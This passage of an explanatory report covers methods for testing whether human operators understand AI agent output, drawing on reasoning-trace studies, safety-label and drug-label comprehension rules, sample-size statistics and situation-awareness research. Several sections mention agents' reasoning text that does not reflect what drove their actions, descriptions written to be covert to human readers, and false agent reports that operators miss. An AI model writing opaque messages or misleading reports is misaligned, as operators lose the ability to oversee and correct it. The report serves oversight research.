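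Other details suggest that participants understood the text well. Levy and colleagues chose the problems from a collection of school maths that educated adults can solve, so that participants could concentrate on the causal links. Participants also often agreed with one another, which suggests that they were following the text and finding similar connections in it. But this remains a guess, because nobody asked them an ordinary comprehension question, such as how many students were left after contemporary dance.

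It would be easy to separate the two abilities by asking each reader both kinds of question about the same passage:

| | Understanding the text | Understanding the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the dance class | What does the model calculate 25% of, and why that number? | Which earlier sentence would change "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" if you removed it? |
| What fixes the right answer | The words of the passage | An experiment on the model |
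| What a wrong answer suggests | The reader has misread the passage. | The passage is a poor guide to what the model relied on, or the reader has misread it. |

If readers scored 90% on the first kind of question and 29% on the second, rewriting the reasoning text in plainer English would help little. If they did badly on both, the text would need work first.

### How much the causal-link test matters to an operator

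Levy and colleagues describe identifying causal links as necessary for a reader's account to match the model's computation. They conclude that people shouldn't take reasoning text at face value, though whether that matters depends on what the operator wants from the text. They don't claim to have measured whether readers understand what a passage says.

If an agent writes that it intends to delete some old backups, an operator has to understand the plan and check whether it is acceptable in order to stop it. Knowing which sentence in the agent's text led to which makes little difference to that decision.

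Suppose the agent has already deleted the wrong backups, and its reasoning text mentions an outdated list of files. The operator corrects the list and assumes the problem is solved. If the list didn't influence the deletion, the agent may delete the wrong backups again. The operator understood the text but not what caused the deletion. The causal-link test result is a good reason to try the agent with the corrected list before relying on it.

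The test may also measure influence poorly, because every answer key depends on what the model writes when it always takes its most likely continuation. Suppose a model assigns a 51% probability to one opening for its next sentence and 49% to another. Deleting a filler phrase might reverse those probabilities, so the model would write a different sentence and the filler would count as influential. In another case, deleting an important fact might lower the probability of the most likely opening from 90% to 60%. That is a far larger effect, but the model would still write the same sentence, so the fact would count as having no influence.

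Levy and colleagues sensibly switched off the randomness, since otherwise the target sentence might change by chance. An alternative is to leave it on, run each version many times, and compare how often the target changes. The right answer would then be the sentence with the largest effect. It would be worth testing whether readers do better against that answer key, because it might contain fewer filler phrases.

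The test also covered only the next sentence, on problems that both models solved every time. A reader who misjudges why a model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters" at that point may still understand how it reached the total. It is usually more useful for an operator to know which part of the text changed the final answer or action.

Even with these reservations, the result is a reason to doubt the common assumption that the text before a "so" or "therefore" produced what comes after it. On these 50 questions, people who read that way learned almost nothing about what the two models had relied on. Both are open models current in 2025, and Levy and colleagues leave open whether the finding extends to proprietary models such as Claude. Nobody has shown that newer models are easier to read this way.

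### Ratings of reasoning text and attempts to redraw it

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati asked 100 participants to rate how interpretable they found four kinds of reasoning text: the original text from DeepSeek R1, summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and step-by-step solutions that an algorithm had generated and verified. Participants rated the original R1 text the least interpretable, but models trained on it performed better than models trained on the other three kinds.

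This suggests that the text that helps a model most can be the text people find hardest to follow, which fits Clark and colleagues' suspicion that training for correct answers doesn't favour clear prose. But readers only rated the text and were not tested on it. A short, tidy summary may feel clearer because it leaves out false starts that an operator may need to see.

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) went further and scored people's answers. Its software sorts reasoning text into types of step and displays them in one of two interactive visualisations. Participants used a visualisation or the raw text, then answered open and fixed questions. They understood the model's reasoning more accurately with either visualisation than with the raw text, and felt the task took less effort.

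The comparison is similar to using a plain control text. Since the underlying reasoning was the same, the better scores indicate that the raw form hinders readers. Operators who read long reasoning texts might benefit from a similar tool, but readers who trust the display will repeat any mistake the software makes in sorting the steps.

ReTrace's questions are about the reasoning as written. Understanding the text better may also make people more confident that it shows what the model relied on, and Levy and colleagues' findings suggest that this confidence could be misplaced. Asking the causal-link questions with and without the visualisation would show whether a clearer display also helps people understand the model's computation, or only the text.

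### Comparing the studies

| Study | Format | Reference reading | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence's second experiment, as The Insider describes it | Language models judged whether messages were clear | None | No people | 30% to 40% of messages unclear in three worlds |
| Carmeli and colleagues | Forced choice among 10 pictures | The flag that GPT-4o was describing | 15 people | 0.85 natural, 0.43 efficient, 0.31 covert; chance level 0.10 |
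| Levy and colleagues | Forced choice among 4 sentences | The sentence whose removal changed the target | 80 graduates with English as their first language | 29.0%; chance level 25% |
| Bhambri and colleagues | Ratings | None | 100 people | Original R1 text rated least interpretable of four kinds |
| *ReTrace* | Open and fixed questions | The reasoning as the text presents it | People using a visualisation or raw text | More accurate with either visualisation |

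Readers scored 31% on covert descriptions, three times the chance level, and 29% on causal links, where chance was only slightly lower. They therefore learned a good deal from descriptions that were meant to be opaque to them, but almost nothing about causal links from maths solutions in plain English. If the distractors were equally tempting, d′, which measures how strongly the evidence favours the right option, would be about 0.9 for the covert descriptions and 0.15 for the causal links. Those values would give scores of about 74% and 54% on a two-option test.

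That contrast makes sense given the reference readings. In the flag game, readers have to work out what a message refers to, and even a strange message can contain clues to that. The causal-link questions are about the model that wrote the text, and even a plainly worded text may not contain the answer.

These tasks don't cover most of the reading an operator does. None of the five studies required people to explain in their own words what one agent had told another, or to say what they would do about it. Only *ReTrace* used open questions, and those were about a model's reasoning on a problem. Nobody has yet shown readers the sentence about the paper and the three cold hands, with its surrounding messages, and scored their answers.

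## Setting the sample size and the pass mark

Suppose a tester shows 50 auditors the message about the three cold hands, and 43 of them explain it correctly. That 86% is good enough if it reaches the pass mark, the lowest score at which the tester accepts that a reader group understands the output.

The tester has to fix the pass mark before seeing any answers. Otherwise, someone who wants the system approved could see a score of 86% and then set the pass mark at 85%. Repeating the test until the system passes also makes it more likely that a system that falls short will be approved. If only 80% of all auditors would understand the message, a sample of 50 still has about a 19% chance of producing 43 or more correct answers, enough to meet an 85% pass mark. With four separate samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 57%. The written plan should therefore also fix the number of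 readers, the scoring rule and the grounds for excluding anyone, and a tester who repeats the test should report every attempt.

Each reader group needs its own result. If 38 of 40 engineers and 5 of 10 auditors understand a message, the combined score is again 86%, although half the auditors can't follow it. The pass mark can also differ by group. For halt orders, a tester might want 95% from engineers, who have to act on them at once, and accept 80% from auditors, who read them a month later.

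Critical misreadings need a separate limit because a total score counts every wrong answer equally. If 10% of readers misread a message and withdraw a sound paper, that message gets the same 90% score as one to which 10% of readers respond "don't know".

### Safety symbols: 85%, 67% or no figure at all

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) publishes the American standard for safety symbols, Z535.3 *Criteria for Safety Symbols*. The foreword to the 2017 edition refers to "the required 85% recognition testing", and *Safety sign comprehension of fiberboard industry employees* gives the same figure for the 2022 edition. However, the general test procedure is in an annex that ANSI labels informative, which means it isn't mandatory.

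An earlier draft of the standard recommended 85% correct answers and at most 5% "critical confusions", or dangerous mistakes, according to the *Symbol Comprehension Testing Protocol* from the International Institute for Information Design (IIID). IIID considers these thresholds adequate for most messages but very unlikely to be achievable for some.

The 2017 edition discouraged multiple-choice tests, mainly because they limit the answers people can give. CPSC's *Meeting of the ANSI Committee Z535 on Safety Signs and Colors* (2021) records that the committee voted that year to allow only open-ended tests, which let people answer without "clues". In Compliance's *ANSI Z535.3* confirms that the 2022 edition dropped multiple choice.

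ISO's test is open-ended too, but its current standard, ISO 9186-1, doesn't set a pass mark. The organisation that adopts the symbol decides the pass mark and how many countries the symbol must be tested in. Researchers still often cite 67% as ISO's pass mark. *Pictograms for safer medication handling by health care workers* attributes it to ISO 9186-1, while *Assessment of the knowledge of graphical symbols* traces it to the 1984 version of ISO 3864, a separate standard on safety signs. In the 2024 edition of one part of ISO 3864, ISO refers designers to a committee web page for the acceptability criteria.

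The choice of pass mark greatly affects how many signs pass. In *A comparative investigation of machine learning algorithms for predicting safety signs comprehension*, only "No smoking" reached 85%, with a score of 89.4%. Another seven signs reached 67%, including "High voltage" at 73.6%. Each pass mark applies equally to all signs, whether they prohibit smoking or warn of electrocution.

### Drug labels: a target for each message

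The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ties the target for comprehension to the harm a misunderstanding could do. Under its non-binding guidance, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), the manufacturer picks the messages with the greatest clinical consequences, such as the dose or when to stop taking the drug, and sets a target for each in advance. The FDA doesn't specify a percentage. A message passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above its target.

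The FDA wants a broad sample of the public that includes people with low literacy in roughly the same proportion as the adult population. The study also has to include enough people with low literacy to judge their results separately. Investigators identify them with a short reading test, because years of schooling are not a reliable substitute.

Manufacturers may mix question formats but should use multiple choice sparingly. A question that only asks whether it is okay for someone to take the drug needs a follow-up such as "Why did you say that?", because people who guess would be right half the time.

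FDA also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as an option when it is the right answer, because people who don't know the answer will choose it because it sounds responsible. "Look at the reviews first" has the same appeal to an operator deciding what to do about the paper, so readers should have to suggest that step themselves.

### Medicine leaflets: 16 of 20

Sherwood's *User test* explains that European Union law requires a medicine's package leaflet to reflect consultation with target patient groups, so that it is "legible, clear and easy to use". Companies usually meet this requirement by interviewing readers. *Readability testing and bridging*, from the Norwegian medicines agency (DMP), describes a structured interview in which people are asked to find information, answer in their own words and respond appropriately to an imagined situation.

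HALMED's *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* requires that 90% of literate adults find the information and that 90% of those show they understand it. Since 0.90 × 0.90 is 0.81, the Croatian agency expresses this as at least 16 of 20 participants. The rule covers only literate adults, which leaves out the people who would struggle most.

The British *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* requires each question to meet the criteria on its own, so companies can't make up for a failed question with good results on others.

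Twenty readers are too few to measure comprehension precisely. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, a piece of information that only 70% of people can find and understand has about a 24% chance of passing. Small samples are more useful for finding faults and fixing them. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) tested a summary on 40 people in four rounds of ten, which gives writers a chance to revise between rounds.

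| Rule | Questions | Readers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI Z535.3, symbols | Open-ended only since 2022 | A suitable test group | 85% correct; a draft also allowed at most 5% critical confusions |
| ISO 9186-1, symbols | Open-ended, on meaning and sometimes action | Age and education recorded; a helper can read the instructions aloud | Set by whoever adopts the symbol; studies often use 67% |
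| FDA, drug labels | Mixed, with little multiple choice | General public, with enough low-literacy readers to assess separately | Lower 95% limit above a target set for each main message |
| HALMED, leaflets | Questions on finding and understanding information | 20 literate adults | 16 of 20 find and understand it |

### What a tester of AI output can borrow

Testers can set a target by the consequences of a mistake for agents as well as for drugs. They can start by calculating how many mistakes a pass mark would allow. An operator who gets 20 halt orders a year and understands 85% of them will fail to understand three. Three failures may be tolerable if each could lose a day's work, but not if one could wipe a customer's database.

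Agents write too many messages to test each one, so the tester can apply the rule against offsetting failures to kinds of message instead. Each important kind, such as halt orders, permission requests and reports of completed work, would have its own pass mark.

Readers who know the subject should also be treated separately. ISO has a general test and another for symbols whose users already know what they refer to, which may be something too specialised for the public. Similarly, a pass by operators who have learned an agent's vocabulary might count, as long as the tester reports their training and doesn't apply their score to newcomers.

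The biggest difference is that a label stays the same. Manufacturers can test text that is nearly identical to what customers will read, and the FDA may ask for a new study when they propose a substantive change, such as a new warning. An agent writes new text every time, so the test can only sample its messages. A new model version, different instructions or different partner agents may change how it writes. Even without such a change, agents can coin expressions during a long run, as those at Emergence did. The tester should state which configuration and period a pass covers, and draw fresh passages after any substantial change.

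A check with a few readers will detect only a large drop in comprehension. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 92% to 85% between two versions, a tester needs about 325 readers for each version.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Articles 13 and 14 of the European Union's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, including those used for decisions such as hiring and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Many coding agents aren't high-risk systems, so these duties don't cover everyone who has to read agent messages.

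The Digital Omnibus amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Neither article specifies a test, a score or a number of readers, and no published standard appears to name a comprehension test for AI output. Regulators have filled a similar gap for drug labels. American law requires only that a label be "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual", and the FDA developed that phrase into advice on questions, samples and confidence intervals. Until someone writes similar advice for "interpret", a provider can claim that operators understand its system's output without testing any of them.

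### How many readers are enough?

If 46 of 50 readers understand a message, the score is 92%, but another 50 readers would probably give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a score *s* from *n* readers, Wilson's formula gives the two ends of the interval as

(s + z²/2n ± z·√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

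with z = 1.96. For 46 of 50, the interval runs from about 81% to 97%. A tester with an 85% pass mark can't claim that the group has reached it, since the true rate could be 82%.

With 50 readers, 48 must be right to bring the lower end of the confidence interval above 85%. This is hard to achieve even for good output. If 92% of the whole group would understand the message, the chance that at least 48 of the 50 readers will is only about 23%. The table shows roughly how many readers are needed for an 80% chance of establishing 85%. FDA suggests planning for at least an 80% chance of success.

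| Share of the group that really understands | Readers needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 80 |
| 92% | 175 |
| 90% | 365 |
| 88% | 1,050 |

A tester who expects a score just above the pass mark needs a very large sample or has to improve the output first. If only 20 people supervise a system and the tester treats them as a sample of future operators, even 20 correct answers give an interval that reaches down to about 84%. With a group this small, the tester could set a lower pass mark in advance or report the result as inconclusive.

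Many studies compare the raw score with the threshold instead. In *Evaluation of pharmaceutical pictogram comprehension among adults in the Philippines*, for example, a pictogram passed if 45 of 52 people interpreted it correctly. The interval for that result starts at about 75%. The raw score accurately describes those 52 people, but it is weak evidence that 85% of the population would understand the pictogram.

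If the output must pass in several groups, the tester doesn't need a stricter threshold for each, because a lucky result in one group isn't enough to pass. But good output is more likely to fail overall. If it has an independent 80% chance of passing in each of four groups, it has a 41% chance of passing in all four. If a pass in any one group counts as success, a lucky pass becomes the larger risk, and the intervals have to be wider.

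The pass mark also has to match the question format. After the usual correction for guessing, a score of 85% falls to 80% on four-option questions and to 70% on two-option questions.

### When nobody makes a critical misreading

Even if none of the 50 readers misreads the message dangerously, the true rate may be well above zero. If a share *r* of the group would misread it that way, the chance of finding none among *n* readers is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 50 readers, that chance drops to 5% when *r* is about 5.8%, so the tester can't rule out a rate of nearly 6%.

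To show with 95% confidence that the rate of critical misreadings is below 5%, the tester needs 59 readers with no critical misreadings, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. If one reader makes a critical misreading, the tester needs 93 readers in total, and if two readers do, 124. These figures use a one-sided limit because only the upper limit on the rate matters here. A tester who prefers the stricter 2.5% error rate that FDA uses for its targets needs 72 readers with no critical misreadings.

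A 5% limit is too loose for some messages. A 1% limit requires 299 readers with no critical misreadings. Few organisations have that many operators, so for the most dangerous messages it may be safer to have the agent use fixed wording and require confirmation before anyone acts.

Small tests can also fail output that is within the limit. If 2% of readers would make a critical misreading, a test with 59 readers has a 70% chance of including at least one who does. The tester should decide beforehand whether one such answer fails the output or leads to testing more readers, and calculate the limit for that plan.

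### Many answers are not many readers

Testing ten people on 50 messages each produces 500 answers. If 460 are right, the formula gives an interval that starts at about 89%, but it treats the answers as coming from 500 different people. Someone who knows what "cold hands" means will probably do well on other messages too, so each further answer from that person adds less information than an answer from a new person.

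A common adjustment divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per reader and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same reader. If ρ is 0.2, the 500 answers count as about 46 independent ones (500/10.8), and the interval starts at about 81%. The calculation for critical misreadings also assumes independent answers, so six people who answer ten questions each can't replace 59 readers.

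Testing many people on a few passages causes the opposite problem. A thousand readers can show very precisely how well people understand five messages, but those five may be unusually easy. When every reader answers about every passage, the variance of the average score is approximately

σ<sub>R</sub>²/R + σ<sub>P</sub>²/P + σ<sub>E</sub>²/(RP)

where *R* is the number of readers and *P* the number of passages. The first two variances describe how much readers differ in ability and passages in difficulty, and σ<sub>E</sub>² covers everything else. More readers shrink the first term but not the second.

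Here are four ways to collect 1,000 answers when the average score is 80%. The example assumes standard deviations of 15 percentage points between readers, 20 between passages and 31 for the remaining variation.

| Design | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 readers, each given the same 100 passages | 5.2 points |
| 25 readers, each given the same 40 passages | 4.5 points |
| 200 readers, each given the same 5 passages | 9.1 points |
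| 1,000 readers, each given a different passage | 1.3 points |

With 200 readers and five passages, the true average for all the agent's messages could easily be 15 points higher or lower than the score. If those five passages were the complete text of a drug label, the error would be only 1.4 points, because the test would cover every passage. So a tester can't simply copy the number of readers from a label study.

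When operators are scarce, giving each reader a different but overlapping set of passages covers more of the output without tiring anyone. The interval can then come from the regression with random effects for readers and passages.

### What to report

FDA asks manufacturers to report how they recruited people, what share of those screened took part, why others were excluded and who failed to finish. It also wants results by literacy group and an analysis of the actual answers alongside the scores, since the two sometimes disagree. A report on AI output needs that and several details that a label study doesn't:

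- The model version, its instructions and tools, and the dates of the messages.
- How the tester chose the passages, and how many had no agreed reference reading.
- The context and time readers had, and whether they used a glossary or chatbot.
- Each group's definition, recruitment, pay and numbers at the start and finish.
- The exact questions and options, and the scores of people who answered without the passage.
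- The source of the reference reading, the scoring guide and the agreement between coders.
- The pass mark and the limit on critical misreadings for each group, with the reasons and the date the tester fixed them.
- Scores for each group and kind of message, with the number of readers and passages, and intervals that allow for repeated answers.
- The number of critical misreadings, with the readers' own words.
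- Any earlier attempts and any departures from the plan.

The main result for the message about the paper could be as short as this: "Of 71 auditors who started, 60 finished and 55 explained the message correctly (92%, 95% interval 82% to 96%). None made a critical misreading, which puts the rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The test showed that the group met the limit on critical misreadings, but not that it met the 85% pass mark."

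## Judging whether a test result carries over to the operator's work

Auditors taking a comprehension test know that the message about the paper matters, because a tester is asking them about it. At work, the same message could arrive among 300 others with nothing to show that it matters.

### How the job differs from the test

Suppose operators open 70% of halt orders in time, understand 92% of the ones they open, and respond correctly to 90% of the ones they understand. They then handle about 58% of the orders correctly (0.70 × 0.92 × 0.90). An ordinary comprehension test estimates only the 92%, so the output could pass even though operators mishandle about 42% of the orders.

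Even 92% may be too high for an operator at the end of a long shift. *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, by Nias, Aryal and colleagues, cites an American military research programme which found that time pressure, overload and ambiguity affect how people interpret information and act on it. Testers can recreate some of these conditions by testing a random half of the operators at the start of a shift and the rest at the end. They can also hide the test messages in a realistic queue, with a time limit based on how long operators spend on messages at work.

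Operators can also get help that is usually unavailable in a test, such as opening the paper, asking a colleague or asking the agent what it meant. If the test allows this too, the tester should record each reader's answers before and after getting help. Suppose 60% of readers understand a message unaided and 85% do after asking the agent. The higher figure applies only to operators who would ask, and those who are confident in a misreading probably won't.

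### Questions in the middle of a task

Researchers in aviation and other high-risk fields often question people while they work. They want to measure situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. The best-known method is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT):

1. The operator does the job in a simulator.
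2. At an unpredictable moment, the tester freezes the simulation and hides the displays.
3. The operator answers questions about the situation.
4. The tester compares the answers with those of experts who know everything about the situation, and the simulation resumes.

To adapt this for agents, a tester could replay a log through the operator's usual screen, then blank the screen and ask the operator whether anyone besides the paper's authors has checked it. If the operator is allowed to halt or redirect the agents, the tester needs live or simulated ones, because a recording can't react to commands.

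An operator who answers wrongly may have misread the message, forgotten it or never opened it. The tester can show the message again and repeat the question. If the operator then answers correctly, the wording is probably clear enough, and the problem is more likely attention or memory.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the displays visible and measures how quickly people answer questions. *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment in which a caller telephoned controllers while they were directing simulated traffic and asked them a question. SPAM suits operators who can search a log, because they only need to know where to find a fact. But a question may also send them to a message they would otherwise have missed.

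*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, which summarises 14 reviews including this one, SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of studies, and SPAM in 64%. In studies that used SAGAT as intended, the figure was 94%. SPAM made performance or workload worse in six of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. However, all the evidence for SAGAT's validity in that summary comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it, and other researchers argue that the questions themselves can change what people notice.

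Few of these studies took place during real work. In one of the 14 reviews, only 12% did. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* that SAGAT's freezes are a large part of the problem. They try recording brain activity instead, but that wouldn't show what an operator thinks "cold hands" means.

Some researchers have found workable compromises. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military command exercise that paused twice a day while staff members answered a questionnaire that popped up on their screens. *Measuring Driver Perception* reports a test on real roads in which drivers answered questions about a junction after crossing it and parking, which was safer but made them rely on memory.

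Agent operators could answer a short question a few times a week about a message they have just dealt with. The questions should cover harmless messages as well as dangerous ones, because otherwise being asked a question would itself be a warning. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* recommends that SAGAT questions be clear, relevant to the job and easy to mark right or wrong, and these questions should be too. Mantua (2023) notes in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that situation awareness is a common requirement for systems under test but that testers have no single standard way to measure it, so there is no official method to copy.

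### Do the scores predict performance?

People with higher awareness scores tend to perform better, but the link is weak on average. Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. If both scores are normally distributed, the average correlation implies that in a random pair of operators, the one with the higher awareness score also performs better about 58% of the time. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, describes the link with performance as moderate.

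Operators' performance depends on skill, tools and luck as well as understanding, so understanding can be essential even if it correlates weakly with performance. But a tester who wants to claim that operators will act well has to measure what the operators do.

The choice of questions can reverse the result. Durso and colleagues tested 12 air traffic control instructors, who answered three questions about the present and three about the future in each scenario. In the SAGAT scenario, instructors who answered more questions about the future correctly had fewer unfinished tasks at the end, while those who answered more questions about the present correctly had more. They suggest that controllers may concentrate on the present at the expense of the future.

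With 12 people, this result could easily be due to chance. The researchers classed someone as good at a type of question if they got at least two out of three right, and since every question had two options, a blind guesser had a 50% chance of doing that. Still, a tester who asks operators only what an agent has done could miss whether they can predict what it will do next.

### How the type of question changed a finding about coding agents

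*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand code after working with an AI system. It gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. A random half worked with an agent that edited their code directly. The other half had a chatbot that offered only generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both systems used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

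The researchers didn't tell the students that comprehension questions would follow, so the experiment was more like ordinary work than most tests are. GPT-5.2 then wrote 12 questions about each student's own code, three of each type below. Students couldn't see their code while answering, apart from any snippets in the questions.

| Question | Options | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
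| Which of these names appear in your code? | Several, with more than one right | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 2 | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 4 | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this code changed? | 4 | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Agent users scored significantly lower on the first three types and about the same on the fourth. A tester who asked only about changes would have found no harm from using an agent, while one who asked only about snippets would have found a gap of 37 points. Correcting for guessing would double that gap, to 19% for agent users against 92% for the others.

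The snippet questions produced the largest gap but are the least like a comprehension test. Both snippets do the same thing, so a student could understand them perfectly and still not remember which one the agent used. Someone who had typed the code would easily remember, and an operator with the log open could look it up.

The questions about purpose are better evidence that agent users understood less, because the students could see the code they had to explain. The gap on those questions was large, at 23 points, but it was under one point on the questions that asked students to choose what would happen after a change, which also take understanding. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the change questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code. The first explanation fits poorly with the scores on the change questions, which were about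 75%, lower than chatbot users scored on the purpose questions.

The result may also be partly due to chance. Given the standard errors, agent users could be anywhere from about 18 points worse to 16 points better on the change questions. The gap is clearly larger on the snippet questions than on the change questions, but with only 54 students, it is less certain that the gaps on the purpose and change questions differ.

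All the students then had 20 minutes to add features to their websites using the chatbot. Those who had used the agent in the first task had built more accurate websites than those who had used the chatbot, but the two groups did about equally well at adding features. Balepur and colleagues attribute this to agent users starting with better code but understanding it less. Students with higher comprehension scores did better at adding features, even after allowing for the quality of their first website, so the comprehension questions seem to have measured something useful for later work. But students' level of understanding wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between them could explain part of the link.

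All 12 questions were closed, so the experiment can't show how many students could have explained their code unaided. It also covers only students and one small project, and professionals who maintain their code for months have more reason to learn it.

### How much should an agent explain?

The agent showed students its edits for approval and summarised what it had done, but some felt no need to check the edits because they could see the finished website. The seven agent users who approved edits file by file at least once averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted edits by sending the next prompt. The seven also tended to know more about programming beforehand, which may explain some of the difference.

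Longer explanations weren't obviously better. Students whose code had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments tended to score higher. The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, the lowest of the four prompting strategies, though they may have asked because they were already confused. More information can still help if people read and understand it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites other research in which AI displays improved operators' awareness when the information was transparent and comprehensible.

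To find out how much detail a report should include, a tester could randomly assign operators to reports with only the result, with the result and the agent's reasons, or with both of those and what the agent expects to happen next. Reading time matters as much as comprehension. Suppose a longer report raises comprehension from 80% to 85% but takes twice as long to read. An operator with just enough time to read all the short reports could read only half of the long ones, and would understand about 43% of the total instead of 80%.

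### Language models in place of human readers

Testing people is slow, but a language model can read the output instead. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, took this approach with 84,396 reasoning texts that 12 open models wrote while working on maths problems, science questions and law-school logic puzzles.

They gave a much weaker model the beginning of a reasoning text and had it finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer beginnings, using only texts that had led to the right answer. Their main measure, transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy over all these lengths:

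transfer utility = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>x</sub> *A*(*x*)

where *A*(*x*) is the share of problems the weaker model solves after reading the first *x*% of the text, and *n* is the number of lengths. If it solves 30% after a quarter of the text, 50% after half, 70% after three-quarters and 90% after the whole text, transfer utility is 60%.

The most accurate reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of the problems but ranked 11th of 12 on transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first on transfer utility with 70% accuracy. Across models and tasks, accuracy and transfer utility correlated at −0.39. One possible reason is that strong models leave out steps that a weaker reader needs.

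Transfer utility also had some practical value. When small models judged whether maths solutions were correct, they raised fewer false alarms on texts from models with high transfer utility. The link disappeared for science questions once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for text length.

None of this involved human readers, and Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that legibility for people could differ. They checked some automatic labels by hand, such as whether a sentence changed course, but this validates only the labels. The rankings were very similar whichever small model did the reading (a correlation of about 0.9), which shows that the models agreed with one another. The 15 people in Carmeli and colleagues' flag game did about as well as the average model, but that is very little evidence for replacing operators with a model.

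For several reasons, a model may follow text that people can't. It has learned vocabulary from far more fields than any one operator. It can also use texts that few operators would read in full before each decision. OpenReasoning-32B, for example, ranked second on transfer utility with texts that averaged 5,716 tokens, or several thousand words. If the reader and writer are closely related models, they may share habits of expression. A model can also sometimes solve the problem without using the text, so testers need to know how well it does with no text.

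Conversely, the two main readers in the experiment, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, may fail on steps that any engineer would find obvious, since both are small models from 2024.

People's predictions of whether others will understand aren't a reliable standard either. In a study by Nias and colleagues, annotators considered how a decision maker would interpret AI answers and rated how well the answers supported comprehension. Their agreement was barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10).

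To check whether a model can stand in for operators, testers should give it and a sample of operators the same questions and compare the results message by message, because matching totals can mislead. If the model and most operators each interpret 80 of 100 messages correctly, their errors could still fall on completely different messages, and testers could not use the model's errors to find the ones that operators misread. Until someone has done this comparison for the reader group in question, a model is best used to choose which messages to test with people.

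### The evidence each claim needs

Each of these claims about operators needs its own evidence, because people can succeed at one task and fail at the next.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Operators can recognise the meaning. | A forced-choice test with believable distractors, and scores well above those of people who haven't seen the message |
| They can state the meaning. | Open-ended answers that they write before seeing any options |
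| They act correctly on it. | Their decisions in a realistic simulation, with their usual tools, workload and time limit |
| They notice when the output is wrong. | A mixture of true and false reports, with access to the files or logs that would expose the false ones |

Noticing errors needs a separate test because a reader can understand a report without noticing that it is false. Durso and colleagues planted errors in two of their scenarios, such as a pilot repeating an instruction wrongly, and the instructors caught only about half of them. When the instructors worked alone, neither their self-ratings nor their SAGAT and SPAM scores predicted how many errors they caught.

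Testers should count false alarms as well as the errors people catch. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are false, and operators flag 80% of those but also 10% of the true ones. They will raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven will be correct. Operators who see that many false alarms may well start approving reports without checking.

The proportion of false reports in the test also affects whether the result carries over. If half the reports are false, readers will soon become suspicious and look harder than they would at work. A long queue with only a few false reports is more realistic, but collecting enough cases then takes many hours of operators' time.

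### When to test again

Each new model needs its own test, even if it comes from the same family as one already tested. Roytburg and colleagues ranked DeepSeek-R1 third for transfer utility, but a smaller model trained on its output came tenth. When a small model checked maths solutions for naturally occurring errors, it scored 0.47 on texts from GPT-OSS-120B and 0.63 on texts from GPT-OSS-20B, where 1 is perfect. The readers in these tests were models, not people, but Clark and colleagues also found clear differences in phrasing between Claude Opus 5 and its successor.

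A prompt change matters if it could affect what the agent writes or what the reader has to do with it. The tester should run a new test if the agent is told to be brief, to write for other agents or to leave out its reasons, or if it is given a partner agent with its own vocabulary. Changing a spending limit probably won't affect the wording, but it may change the right response to a permission request, so the tester has to check the answer key.

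Whether a result carries over also depends on who reads the output and in what form. If operators start reading automatic summaries instead of full messages, the old result no longer applies to what they read. A company that moves oversight from engineers to auditors needs results from auditors.

A quick first check is to run the old and new versions on the same 50 tasks and compare the length of their messages, the number of unfamiliar expressions and a model reader's scores. People can then read the messages that changed most, along with a random sample of the rest. The model reader's scores alone aren't enough to approve the new version, because the model may correctly interpret new jargon that operators don't understand. For halt orders and other messages where a misreading could do serious harm, operators should retake the test after every model change.

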